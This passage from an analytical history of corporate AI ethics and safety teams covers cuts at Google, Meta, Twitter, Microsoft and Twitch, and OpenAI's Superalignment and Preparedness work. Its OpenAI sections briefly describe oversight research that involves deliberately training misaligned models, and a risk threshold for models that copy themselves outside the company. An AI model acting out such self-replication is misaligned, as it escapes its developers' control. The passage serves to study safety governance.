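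The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering. A Bloomberg report in Fortune described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Kacholia no longer oversaw the ethics researchers, which met one of the demands Gebru's colleagues had sent to Pichai in December. But Croak reported to Dean, whose decisions had helped start the dispute, and Gebru did not get her job back. Mitchell, who was still officially an employee, learned of the reorganisation from the press and wrote of being "completely erased and my team taken", according to Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*. In April the team's most senior ally, the research manager Samy Bengio, resigned.

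On 11 May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double her staff to 200 researchers in the coming years, and that Pichai had promised a larger budget for the team that checks products for harm and discrimination. "It severely damages the brand if things aren't done in an ethical way," she said, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Kanebridge News reprinted as *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*. Few executives have linked public attention to a safety team's size so directly. The scandal had already led a leading conference on AI fairness to drop Google as a sponsor and the researcher Luke Stark to turn down a $60,000 grant from the company.

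A year later, nobody outside Google could tell whether it was keeping the promise. Tech Brew asked for a timetable and for figures on staff and funding for its article *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light*, and Google provided neither. Croak said the teams were still growing. Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left in February 2022 to join Gebru's new institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened." But Hanna was a critic of Google and had been gone for several months, and Google's phrase "the coming years" set no deadline. Outsiders could confirm the reorganisation, which had brought five or six teams into one division.

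The division's powers had apparently not grown. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to ask for an ethics review, and a product would go ahead if his colleagues failed to convince its makers that ethics would improve it. He still thought Google was heading in the right direction, and said YouTube and the team behind the Safe Search filter did ask for reviews. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said the merger had given the work clearer leadership and more visibility. Hanna called the process for approving research papers, the original cause of the dispute, "arbitrary", and Google would not say whether it had changed the process.

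This looks much like decoupling. Public attention led Google to create a new structure, appoint a senior leader and promise growth, but product teams could still ignore the researchers. The promise covered a division of about 100 people, so Google could have kept it in full without replacing the two leaders the small Ethical AI team had lost, who had been willing to criticise the company's own technology in print.

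### Meta and Twitter, autumn 2022

The next ethics teams to close had attracted much less publicity. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. About two dozen engineers and specialists in ethics and civil rights on the team had advised product groups on possible harms to society. According to PC Gamer, they advised Facebook Dating against a filter that would have let users select people by race. PC Gamer also noted that the team seems to date from the aftermath of the 2016 American election.

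When Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, it said that it remained committed to the team's goals. Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its “Responsible Innovation Team* (2022) reported that the company thought teams working on specific issues would use the resources better. Most of the staff moved to other jobs at Meta. By the company's account, the team's work was being integrated into other teams. However, a general team can raise a problem that no specific team has been told to look for.

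Elon Musk dismissed all but one member of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team within about a week of buying the company at the end of October 2022. The 18-member team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had helped fix an image-cropping program that appeared to favour white faces. It had also run a "bias bounty", which paid outsiders who could demonstrate bias in Twitter's systems.

Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, reported that members of Twitter's ethics team knew Musk intended to close it and rushed to publish months of research before he took over. Joan Deitchman, one of the team's managers, wrote afterwards that Twitter had lost the people studying how its algorithms amplify some posts over others (Desmond, *Update on AI Ethics*). Twitter did not explain why it closed the team, but Musk defended the layoffs as a whole by saying that the company was losing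 more than $4 million a day.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in stages, and a recording of one meeting is unusually direct evidence of why. The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. A former team member told Platformer, in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, that designers often could not tell how those rules applied to their products, so the team showed them and created rules where none existed. The team also invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do.

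By 2022 its members were studying the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. They wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The memo recommended blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace where users who searched for an artist could buy their work.

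In the memo, the team appealed to Microsoft's fear of bad publicity, warning that complaints from artists could damage its brand. Microsoft released the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Employees said the company had adopted neither recommendation, while the company said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true if Microsoft made some other, smaller change. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued another company, Stability AI, alleging that it had used more than 12 million Getty pictures without permission to train an image generator, so the team had at least identified a real legal problem.

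Also in October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, to customers quickly. He said much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company.

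One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always been concerned with Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". When others asked whether the team was finished, he replied, "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving." Its work would move from a central group to the individual product teams. Microsoft transferred most of the members, and those who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans.

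On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members in an online meeting that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Microsoft said this affected fewer than ten roles and counted them among the 10,000 job cuts it had announced in January, which is probably why some newspapers dated the closure to January.

In its defence, Microsoft told Platformer that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. Three groups working on AI risks remained, and some former ethics team members had found places in them. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, said that Microsoft had "worked hard to institutionalise" the work across the company, in a Financial Times report reprinted by Creatori di Futuro as *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* (2023).

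Former and remaining members thought Microsoft had lost the people who connected its written principles to product design, though they did not claim that it had stopped all ethics work. One said the decision had exposed both the business and human beings to risk. Microsoft answered that people inside the product teams now did this work. Its figure of "hundreds" of people doesn't show how many of them had the job or the standing to object to a launch. But even the dedicated team had failed to get its two main recommendations for the image tool adopted, so its authority was already limited before Microsoft cut it.

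Montgomery's remarks are better evidence than a press statement because he was explaining the decision to the people it affected and did not expect to be quoted. But they apply to the October transfers. The general layoffs may have mattered as much in the final cut in March, since eliminating a team of seven that had already lost most of its work was an easy way to save money.

### Twitch and Meta's Responsible AI team

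Later in March 2023, Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, laid off the handful of people on its responsible AI team. Twitch had set up the team only the year before, to look for discrimination in the algorithms that recommend streamers to viewers. At the company's conference for streamers, the team's product manager had asked attendees to fill in demographic surveys so the team could check for bias, and had said Twitch was committed to leading the field.

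Twitch closed the team during a round of layoffs that cut about 400 of its 2,500 jobs. A spokesperson pointed to a blog post in which the chief executive blamed the wider economy. According to a person familiar with the change, every team that worked on an AI product would now be responsible for bias in it. Twitch had laid off the specialists rather than moving them to those teams, so the change was not integration. A former member said that Twitch had also reassigned other staff who worked on bias as part of their jobs.

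Google also cut some responsible AI staff in early 2023, a person close to the company said, during layoffs of about 12,000 people. Google would not say how many. A spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate" and that Google was still investing in those teams.

Meta's Responsible AI team was separate from Responsible Innovation and lasted a year longer. It published more than 20 "system cards", public descriptions of how the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram work. In 2022, Meta began to spread the team's staff among product groups. That year, according to Benzinga, the team's technical lead, Esteban Arcaute, began shifting its work towards compliance with regulations. Jérôme Pesenti, Meta's former head of AI, thought this "reasonable" but acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it.

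In November 2023 Meta split up what was left of its responsible AI team. Most of the staff moved to the group that builds its generative AI products, which produce text or images, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure. Verdict described the move as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the former members would continue to support such work across the company. The transfer could have given the researchers more influence over launches than before, since the generative AI group was Meta's most important new product group, but it also made them answerable to the people responsible for launching the products.

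### Why ethics teams shrank while AI was in the news

Half of these cuts came before ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022 and set off a surge of interest in AI. Even so, the cuts have become the standard argument against the idea that safety teams follow public attention, because companies were closing ethics teams as interest grew.

| Cut | Timing relative to ChatGPT's release | Part of wider layoffs? | What happened to the staff |
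|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Almost three months before | No | Most moved to other teams |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, reduced to seven | One to two months before | No, a reorganisation | Most moved to other teams |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | About four weeks before | Yes | All but one lost their jobs |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society, closed | Three months after | Yes | Fewer than ten lost their jobs |
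| Twitch, responsible AI | Almost four months after | Yes | A handful lost their jobs |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Almost a year after | No | Most moved to generative AI |

Only the closures at Microsoft, Twitch and Meta's Responsible AI team happened during the surge in public attention to AI. These three are enough to show that attention to AI in general did not protect an ethics team. Platformer reported the Microsoft closure in mid-March 2023 and other outlets repeated the story widely, yet Twitch cut its own team about a week later.

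Publicity may even have made such decisions easier. In *'It's an especially bad time'* (Duffy, 2023), Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, which studies online safety, argued that Musk's cuts at Twitter had "provided cover" for other companies. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, pointed out that technology firms had spent years building up safety staff and were still being criticized, so chief executives might reasonably wonder whether the investment was worth it. Both are outsiders' guesses about executives' motives, but Harbath's is more interesting for the attention explanation. It suggests that a company may cut a team it keeps for the sake of its reputation, even while attention is still high, if the team isn't improving that reputation.

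#### Layoffs across the industry

Technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people since the start of 2022, according to Bove, and only dozens of them were ethics staff. Companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting jobs everywhere. Chowdhury said that firms saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center", which would make it a likely target for cuts.

Layoffs alone would explain why ethics teams lost some people, but managers evidently chose to eliminate whole teams. Twitch cut about 16 percent of its workforce and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023), about 15 percent of the staff who watched for abusive behaviour, but it cut the entire responsible AI team. Microsoft's 10,000 layoffs came to less than 5 percent of its employees but included everyone left in Ethics and Society. The Twitch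 staff who dealt with abuse fared no worse than the company as a whole, presumably because users would notice their absence at once.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Small teams are more likely than large ones to vanish, and journalists wrote about the teams that vanished. A team that lost a sixth of its members would rarely have made the news. Layoffs also can't explain Meta's two reorganisations or Microsoft's transfers in October 2022, when most people kept their jobs.

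#### Pressure to release products

Product pressure best explains why Microsoft closed its ethics team, since the executive in charge gave it as his reason. Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, and it relaunched Bing with OpenAI's technology a month before it closed the team. The same explanation fits Meta's Responsible AI team, most of whose members moved to products that Meta was hurrying to build. Current and former employees of Facebook and Google told the Washington Post that their companies had once moved cautiously and listened to internal teams' questions about social effects, but were now speeding up to match their competitors.

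Competition over AI explains the other cases less well. Twitter was not competing to build AI when Musk dismissed its ethics researchers, and he was cutting most of the company at the time. Meta closed Responsible Innovation before ChatGPT alarmed OpenAI's rivals. Twitch used AI mainly to recommend streams, although its parent company was competing in AI.

ChatGPT drew headlines and started a race to release AI products. The publicity might have given a company a reason to keep its ethics team, but it also gave executives a reason to resent anyone who slowed a launch. The second effect seems to have been stronger at Microsoft in early 2023.

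#### A shift from fairness to other harms

Perhaps attention to AI was rising while attention to the particular harms that ethics teams studied was falling. Duffy and the Washington Post traced many of these teams to the period after the 2016 election, when the public was angry about misinformation and foreign propaganda on social media. By 2022, six years later, Congress had passed few new rules in response to that anger. Under Downs's cycle, public attention would decline at about this stage, and Responsible Innovation at Meta fits that pattern well.

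A more specific version of the argument is that alarm about far more powerful AI displaced concern about discrimination. Chowdhury argued something similar in March 2023, when Musk and many researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. She worried that questions about more powerful AI would distract from existing problems, such as how to stop a bank's chatbot from using racial slurs. The letter came too late to have caused the cuts, since it appeared after Microsoft and Twitch had closed their teams and in the same week as the main newspaper reports about the closures. The press was also still covering everyday harms that winter, when Bing's new chatbot was arguing with its users and artists were protesting against image generators.

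The shift more convincingly explains why companies did not rebuild the teams afterwards. *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* (2025) reported that ethics roles, including AI ethicists and algorithm auditors, made up 58 percent of jobs in responsible technology in 2021 and 8 percent in 2025. That share could have fallen because other jobs multiplied, so it doesn't prove that ethics jobs disappeared. But Lisa Talia Moretti, a British AI ethics consultant, found in October 2024 that work in her field had dropped sharply, according to The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025). Other kinds of safety work were growing by then. In March 2023, while its larger rivals were explaining their cuts, OpenAI told the Washington Post that it was enlarging its teams for policy research, alignment, and trust and safety.

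## 2023: alarm about advanced AI and the teams founded that year

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one that first powered ChatGPT. On 29 March newspapers reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the milder letter of 2015. The institute now asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no major laboratory paused.

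On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and proposed a government agency to license the most capable models. On May 30, he joined hundreds of researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement on AI risk. The statement, which The New Atlantis reprinted, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

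On 21 July OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House to test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to let outsiders do some of the testing, and to guard the models against theft. They faced no specific penalty for breaking these commitments. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

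Journalists, academics and protesting employees had driven the wave of public attention in 2018, mostly against the companies' wishes. In 2023 the heads of the companies were among the people raising the alarm. This makes it harder to tell whether a safety team founded that summer was a response to public attention or came from the same private worries that led Altman to sign the statement.

Those worries predated the wave of public attention. The New Atlantis cited a 2022 survey in which experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This fits what Anthony Downs called the pre-problem stage, when experts are alarmed but the public is indifferent.

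### Superalignment and its plan

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July, five weeks after the extinction statement. The team aimed to find ways to control superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

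Training on people's judgements, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT, stops working once a system does things that people can't judge, such as writing a program too long for anyone to check. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, and run many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems. To trust the first one, the team needed three things:

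1. **A training method that works beyond human judgement.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model applies what it has learned from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. **A way to check the result.** Software would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. **A test of the whole process.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them.

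Leike explained the schedule to Daniel Filan (2023) in *24*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk. The team wanted to know after two years which techniques could make the automated researcher trustworthy, and to have mostly finished the researcher after three, leaving a year to use it. He said that if AI progress was slow, the models might not be good enough by then, but superintelligence would also be further away.

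Filan raised an objection that many critics share. A system that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan and very good at thinking about how AI could go wrong, which sounds dangerous. And if people can already align such a system, it is unclear what problems they would need it to solve. Leike replied that researchers could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, so it would not need long-term goals of its own. They could also accept a weaker but safer system, because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete with other companies' products. Its first job would be to help align a slightly better version of itself, not to align a superintelligence straight away.

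Filan answered that choosing the next experiment well already requires understanding the big picture. Leike thought people could supply that understanding in the instructions and judge each suggestion. This seems reasonable for the early stages. But Leike also wanted to automate 99 percent or more of the work, and people would then be checking only a small part of what the system did. Leike called the matter "an empirical question". OpenAI had already conceded in 2022 that the weakest models able to help might be too dangerous to use.

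Other critics thought OpenAI should not be working toward superintelligence at all. Later in July, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, by the entrepreneur Liron Shapira, repeated the March letter's demand for a pause. Shapira noted that one member of the new group called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team.

### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI's announcement also promised that over four years the company would devote to the problem 20 percent of the compute (computing power) it had "secured to date". The words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023. The South China Morning Post left those words out, which made the promise sound like a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would obtain by 2027. In October, in an update for the Bletchley Park summit, OpenAI (2023) removed the ambiguity by referring to the compute it "had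 secured by June 2023".

The two readings lead to very different amounts of computing power. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be 2.5 percent of its total three years later. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received, which would make the pledge more than a fifth of the machines then running. OpenAI gave no figure in chips or dollars, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

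OpenAI pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main research bet on that problem but expected many other teams to contribute, so on a strict reading, work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20 percent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised share before OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024.

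### What was new about Superalignment

OpenAI already had an alignment team, which Leike told Filan had two halves in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's best current models, including GPT-4, and "scalable alignment" worked on problems that did not exist yet. He said ChatGPT's success had turned the practical work into a product effort involving a hundred people or more across many other teams, while the scalable work was "now basically what the superalignment team does". Most of the old team had joined the new one, Leike wrote on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

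The central idea also predated 2023. Leike had written about it on a personal blog in March 2022, and that August he, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described it in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They listed three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research. They argued that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so people could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing AI systems' work. The July 2023 plan depends on the same argument.

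Superalignment mostly brought new resources and commitments to OpenAI's alignment work. The chief scientist made it the main focus of his research, which gave alignment a more powerful advocate than before. OpenAI set a public deadline, and Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed that deadline. The company also began recruiting machine-learning engineers who had never worked on alignment. The research also changed somewhat. In 2022 Leike and colleagues had admitted that OpenAI was "underinvested" in robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and the 2023 plan made both central.

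Superalignment was largely half of an existing team under a new name, with a promotion and a budget. OpenAI added less that summer than the word "founding" suggests, but the launch was more than a publicity exercise, because the pledge would have been expensive to keep.

### Preparedness and its first framework

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley Park summit. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would lead it. The team would measure how dangerous the company's models were, forecast how dangerous the next ones would be, and write the rules for responding to those dangers. OpenAI also offered $25,000 in credits for its services to each of the ten people who submitted the best ideas about catastrophic misuse. It received hundreds of entries, and about 70 percent stressed that its models could make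 malicious people more persuasive.

The rules followed on 18 December as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. The team would track four such risks and rate every leading model low, medium, high or critical on each. A model had to meet conditions like these to receive the upper three ratings:

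| Risk | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by halving the time a key task takes | Finds valuable flaws in well-defended systems, and ways to exploit them, without human help | Does so for flaws of every severity in all software |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives experts real help in creating a known threat | Lets someone with basic training create a threat | Lets anyone create a known threat |
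| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a whole country | Persuades almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as rented servers | Does open-ended engineering that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself outside the company with little instruction |

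Testers would score each model twice for each risk. For the first score, they would try to bring out the model's worst behaviour without safeguards, including by training it further for the particular misuse. For the second, they would repeat the tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI promised to run the tests throughout development, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

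If a model scored high or critical without safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security to prevent its theft. If it still scored high with safeguards, OpenAI could not release it. If it still scored critical, OpenAI could not develop it further, except to make it safer. In a worked example, a newly trained model rates high on persuasion. The company protects it against theft by foreign disinformation groups, adds safeguards until the rating falls to medium, and then releases it.

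These commitments were unusually specific for a technology company, but they left OpenAI considerable discretion. It could lower a rating by offering the model only to trusted customers, and it described its thresholds as "speculative". The sample scorecard had an X in place of most numbers. This was honest for a new field, but it meant outsiders could not yet tell how a given test result would become a rating.

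The framework also gave the Preparedness team no power to stop a launch. The team would write a monthly report. A Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company would review the team's recommendations and pass them to Altman or a deputy, who would make the decision. The board could reverse that decision. Altman could also decide without the advisory group, which, according to the document, had no ability to "filibuster".

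The board's power to overrule the chief executive was a delicate subject that December. On 17 November OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, had dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. After that, the board would probably hesitate to block a launch that Altman wanted.

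Leike had described to Filan a hypothetical launch that would test such rules. A company has a capable model that is "probably fine", and waiting costs it perhaps a billion dollars a week. Its experts ask for a week's delay, find nothing conclusive, and ask for another. Written thresholds help because the company has decided in advance what result would justify waiting, but they help less when the evidence falls near a threshold and the person weighing it is also responsible for revenue.

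### Three teams for three kinds of risk

By the end of the year, OpenAI had divided its safety work among Safety Systems, which dealt with products already in use, Superalignment, which dealt with systems that did not exist yet, and Preparedness. In the December talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the first two at opposite ends of a spectrum, with people exploiting OpenAI's current systems at one end and "bad AIs doing bad things to people" at the other. Preparedness covered the risks in between, including how much more harm malicious people could do as the models improved.

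In March, OpenAI told the Washington Post that it was enlarging its trust and safety division. Dave Willner, the division's head, stepped down in July. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* relays a report by The Information that the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with the three teams. This happened within months of the March statement, while AI was getting more public attention than ever before. As with Google's Responsible Innovation team, the head left first and the work was split up later.

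The split also predated the December news about it. OpenAI had already described the work of all three teams in its October update for the summit, so they existed before both the summit and the fight over Altman's job. Dating the reorganisation from the December reports would wrongly place it after both events.

### What the dates can show

The table gives the time between each public event and the announcement of each team.

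| Public event | Superalignment, 5 July | Preparedness, 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter in the news, 29 March | 98 days after the event | 211 days after |
| Senate hearing, 16 May | 50 days after | 163 days after |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | 36 days after | 149 days after |
| White House commitments, 21 July | 16 days before | 97 days after |
| Start of the Bletchley Park summit, 1 November | 119 days before | 6 days before |

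Altman and other chief executives had discussed AI risks at the White House on 4 May, so when OpenAI announced Superalignment, it may have been responding to public commitments it expected to make. But the research programme and most of the staff were in place before ChatGPT came out, so the attention of 2023 could at most have affected the effort's size, name and announcement.

Several private developments could explain the same changes. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its public release, so its staff had an early reason to take more capable systems seriously. ChatGPT had drawn the practical half of the alignment team into product work and left the other half needing a clearer purpose. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 he saw the first results that made him confident the company could scale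 up models that reason step by step. He and a colleague spent the night at the office trying to absorb the idea that machines would become "meaningfully smarter" than the two of them within their lifetimes. Pachocki does not connect that night with Superalignment, and it may have come after the team was announced. Still, people inside OpenAI evidently had reasons for alarm based on information the press did not have.

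The evidence that public attention shaped the founding of Preparedness is stronger, because OpenAI itself connected the two. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for the summit, and OpenAI presented the new team alongside its contributions. In December Mądry told senators, in the written *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), that the company's safety work, including on catastrophic risk, was one way of meeting its July commitments. A company has an interest in telling politicians that it is doing what they asked, so this is weaker evidence than an internal memo would be. But the team's duties match the commitments closely.

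Even here, OpenAI already had much in place. Before releasing GPT-4, it had asked outside experts to test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It had also asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. These were three of the four risks that Preparedness later tracked. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that had to approve the release of the most capable models, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI told the summit that it was using lessons from that review to write the new framework. Competition may also have contributed, since Anthropic had published its own safety framework in September, five weeks before OpenAI announced the team.

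The Bletchley Park summit most likely determined when OpenAI announced Preparedness. The company announced the team six days before the summit but needed another seven weeks to finish the framework. Announcing the team first makes sense if its first job was to write the framework, but the choice of that week in October is hard to explain without the summit. The announcements do not give the dates when OpenAI's executives approved the jobs and the budget, so it is unclear whether the company would have founded the team anyway, perhaps later and with fewer people.

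## 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's closures and the turn in policy

### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, ten months into the team's four-year plan. Ilya Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". His co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned the same week and was much more critical. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Bloomberg reported the team's dissolution on 17 May as well.

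OpenAI moved the about 25 people still on the Superalignment team to other jobs in its research division, where some continued similar projects. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". This meant more work on the models OpenAI was then building and less theory about later ones. But closer testing of current models doesn't address the concern behind Superalignment, which was about AI whose work people can't judge.

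Several safety specialists still liked the merger. They told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. In the same article, The Information warned that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

### Whether the computing power arrived

Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites people who said Superalignment never got the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's mid-2023 computing power. They said the company gave the team an ordinary allocation, which it reset every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but executives routinely turned the team down. According to these people, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira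 Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

One source said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. The promise might have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, but the closure made the promise very hard to keep.

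The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win an argument about chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if chips were always scarce and became harder to get without Sutskever.

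All these sources were anonymous, but they had reason to be. OpenAI made departing employees agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, or they could lose shares they had already earned. When Vox published the terms that May, Altman said he had not known about them and was "genuinely embarrassed", and he promised to change them. Publicity changed this practice within days. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left earlier is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

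Policymakers were still paying attention to AI safety when OpenAI closed the team, so fading attention can't explain the closure. In the following week, governments held a second international AI safety summit, in Seoul, where OpenAI and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's Senate passed a major AI safety bill. The timing fits the leaders' resignations much better, but OpenAI could have kept the team under John Schulman, a co-founder whom it was calling its head of alignment science by the end of May. The company had also refused the team's requests for chips, which suggests that it had lost interest in a separate unit before the leaders resigned. Commercial pressure is the most likely reason, although some of the chips may have gone to other researchers, since research on more capable models needs them too.

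### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024. That August he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety remained at the company, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). His estimate covered people working to keep future, much more capable systems from causing a catastrophe and excluded staff who worked on the safety of ChatGPT.

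Kokotajlo had left the company four months earlier and had no personnel records to support his estimate, but he still had friends doing this work there. The article names eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. If Kokotajlo counted those two and himself, that accounts for 11 of roughly 14 departures, which makes his estimate credible. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and gave no figure.

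Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up", but Schulman gave a milder reason when he left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (2024). Leike had already gone to Anthropic. A rival that hires alignment researchers makes it easier for them to leave, and each departure gives those who remain less reason to stay.

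Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, gave a much larger number in spring 2026, when he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that about 200 people worked on safety at the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He included the people who build safeguards, test models and investigate abuse, so OpenAI could have lost half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024 while its total safety staff grew. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of Superalignment's research, so it is unclear how much of that research had stopped.

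### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's post, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it. Five senior employees joined them, including Schulman and Aleksander Mądry, the head of the Preparedness team.

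Superalignment had run experiments and the committee's members would do no research, but journalists mostly mistook the committee for a replacement. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled. A better criticism was that Altman would advise the board on whether his own company was careful enough. The Information pointed out that the committee's four directors made up half of the eight-member board. An observer quoted by Carrier Management (2024) thought the committee marked the end of OpenAI's transition to a commercial company.

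The timing suggests that the board was responding to the criticism, which had continued for more than a week alongside a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. OpenAI gave a different reason. It had just begun training its next major model, and a board might well set up a review at that point anyway. Still, OpenAI welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment" in its announcement, so it evidently knew how the public would read it.

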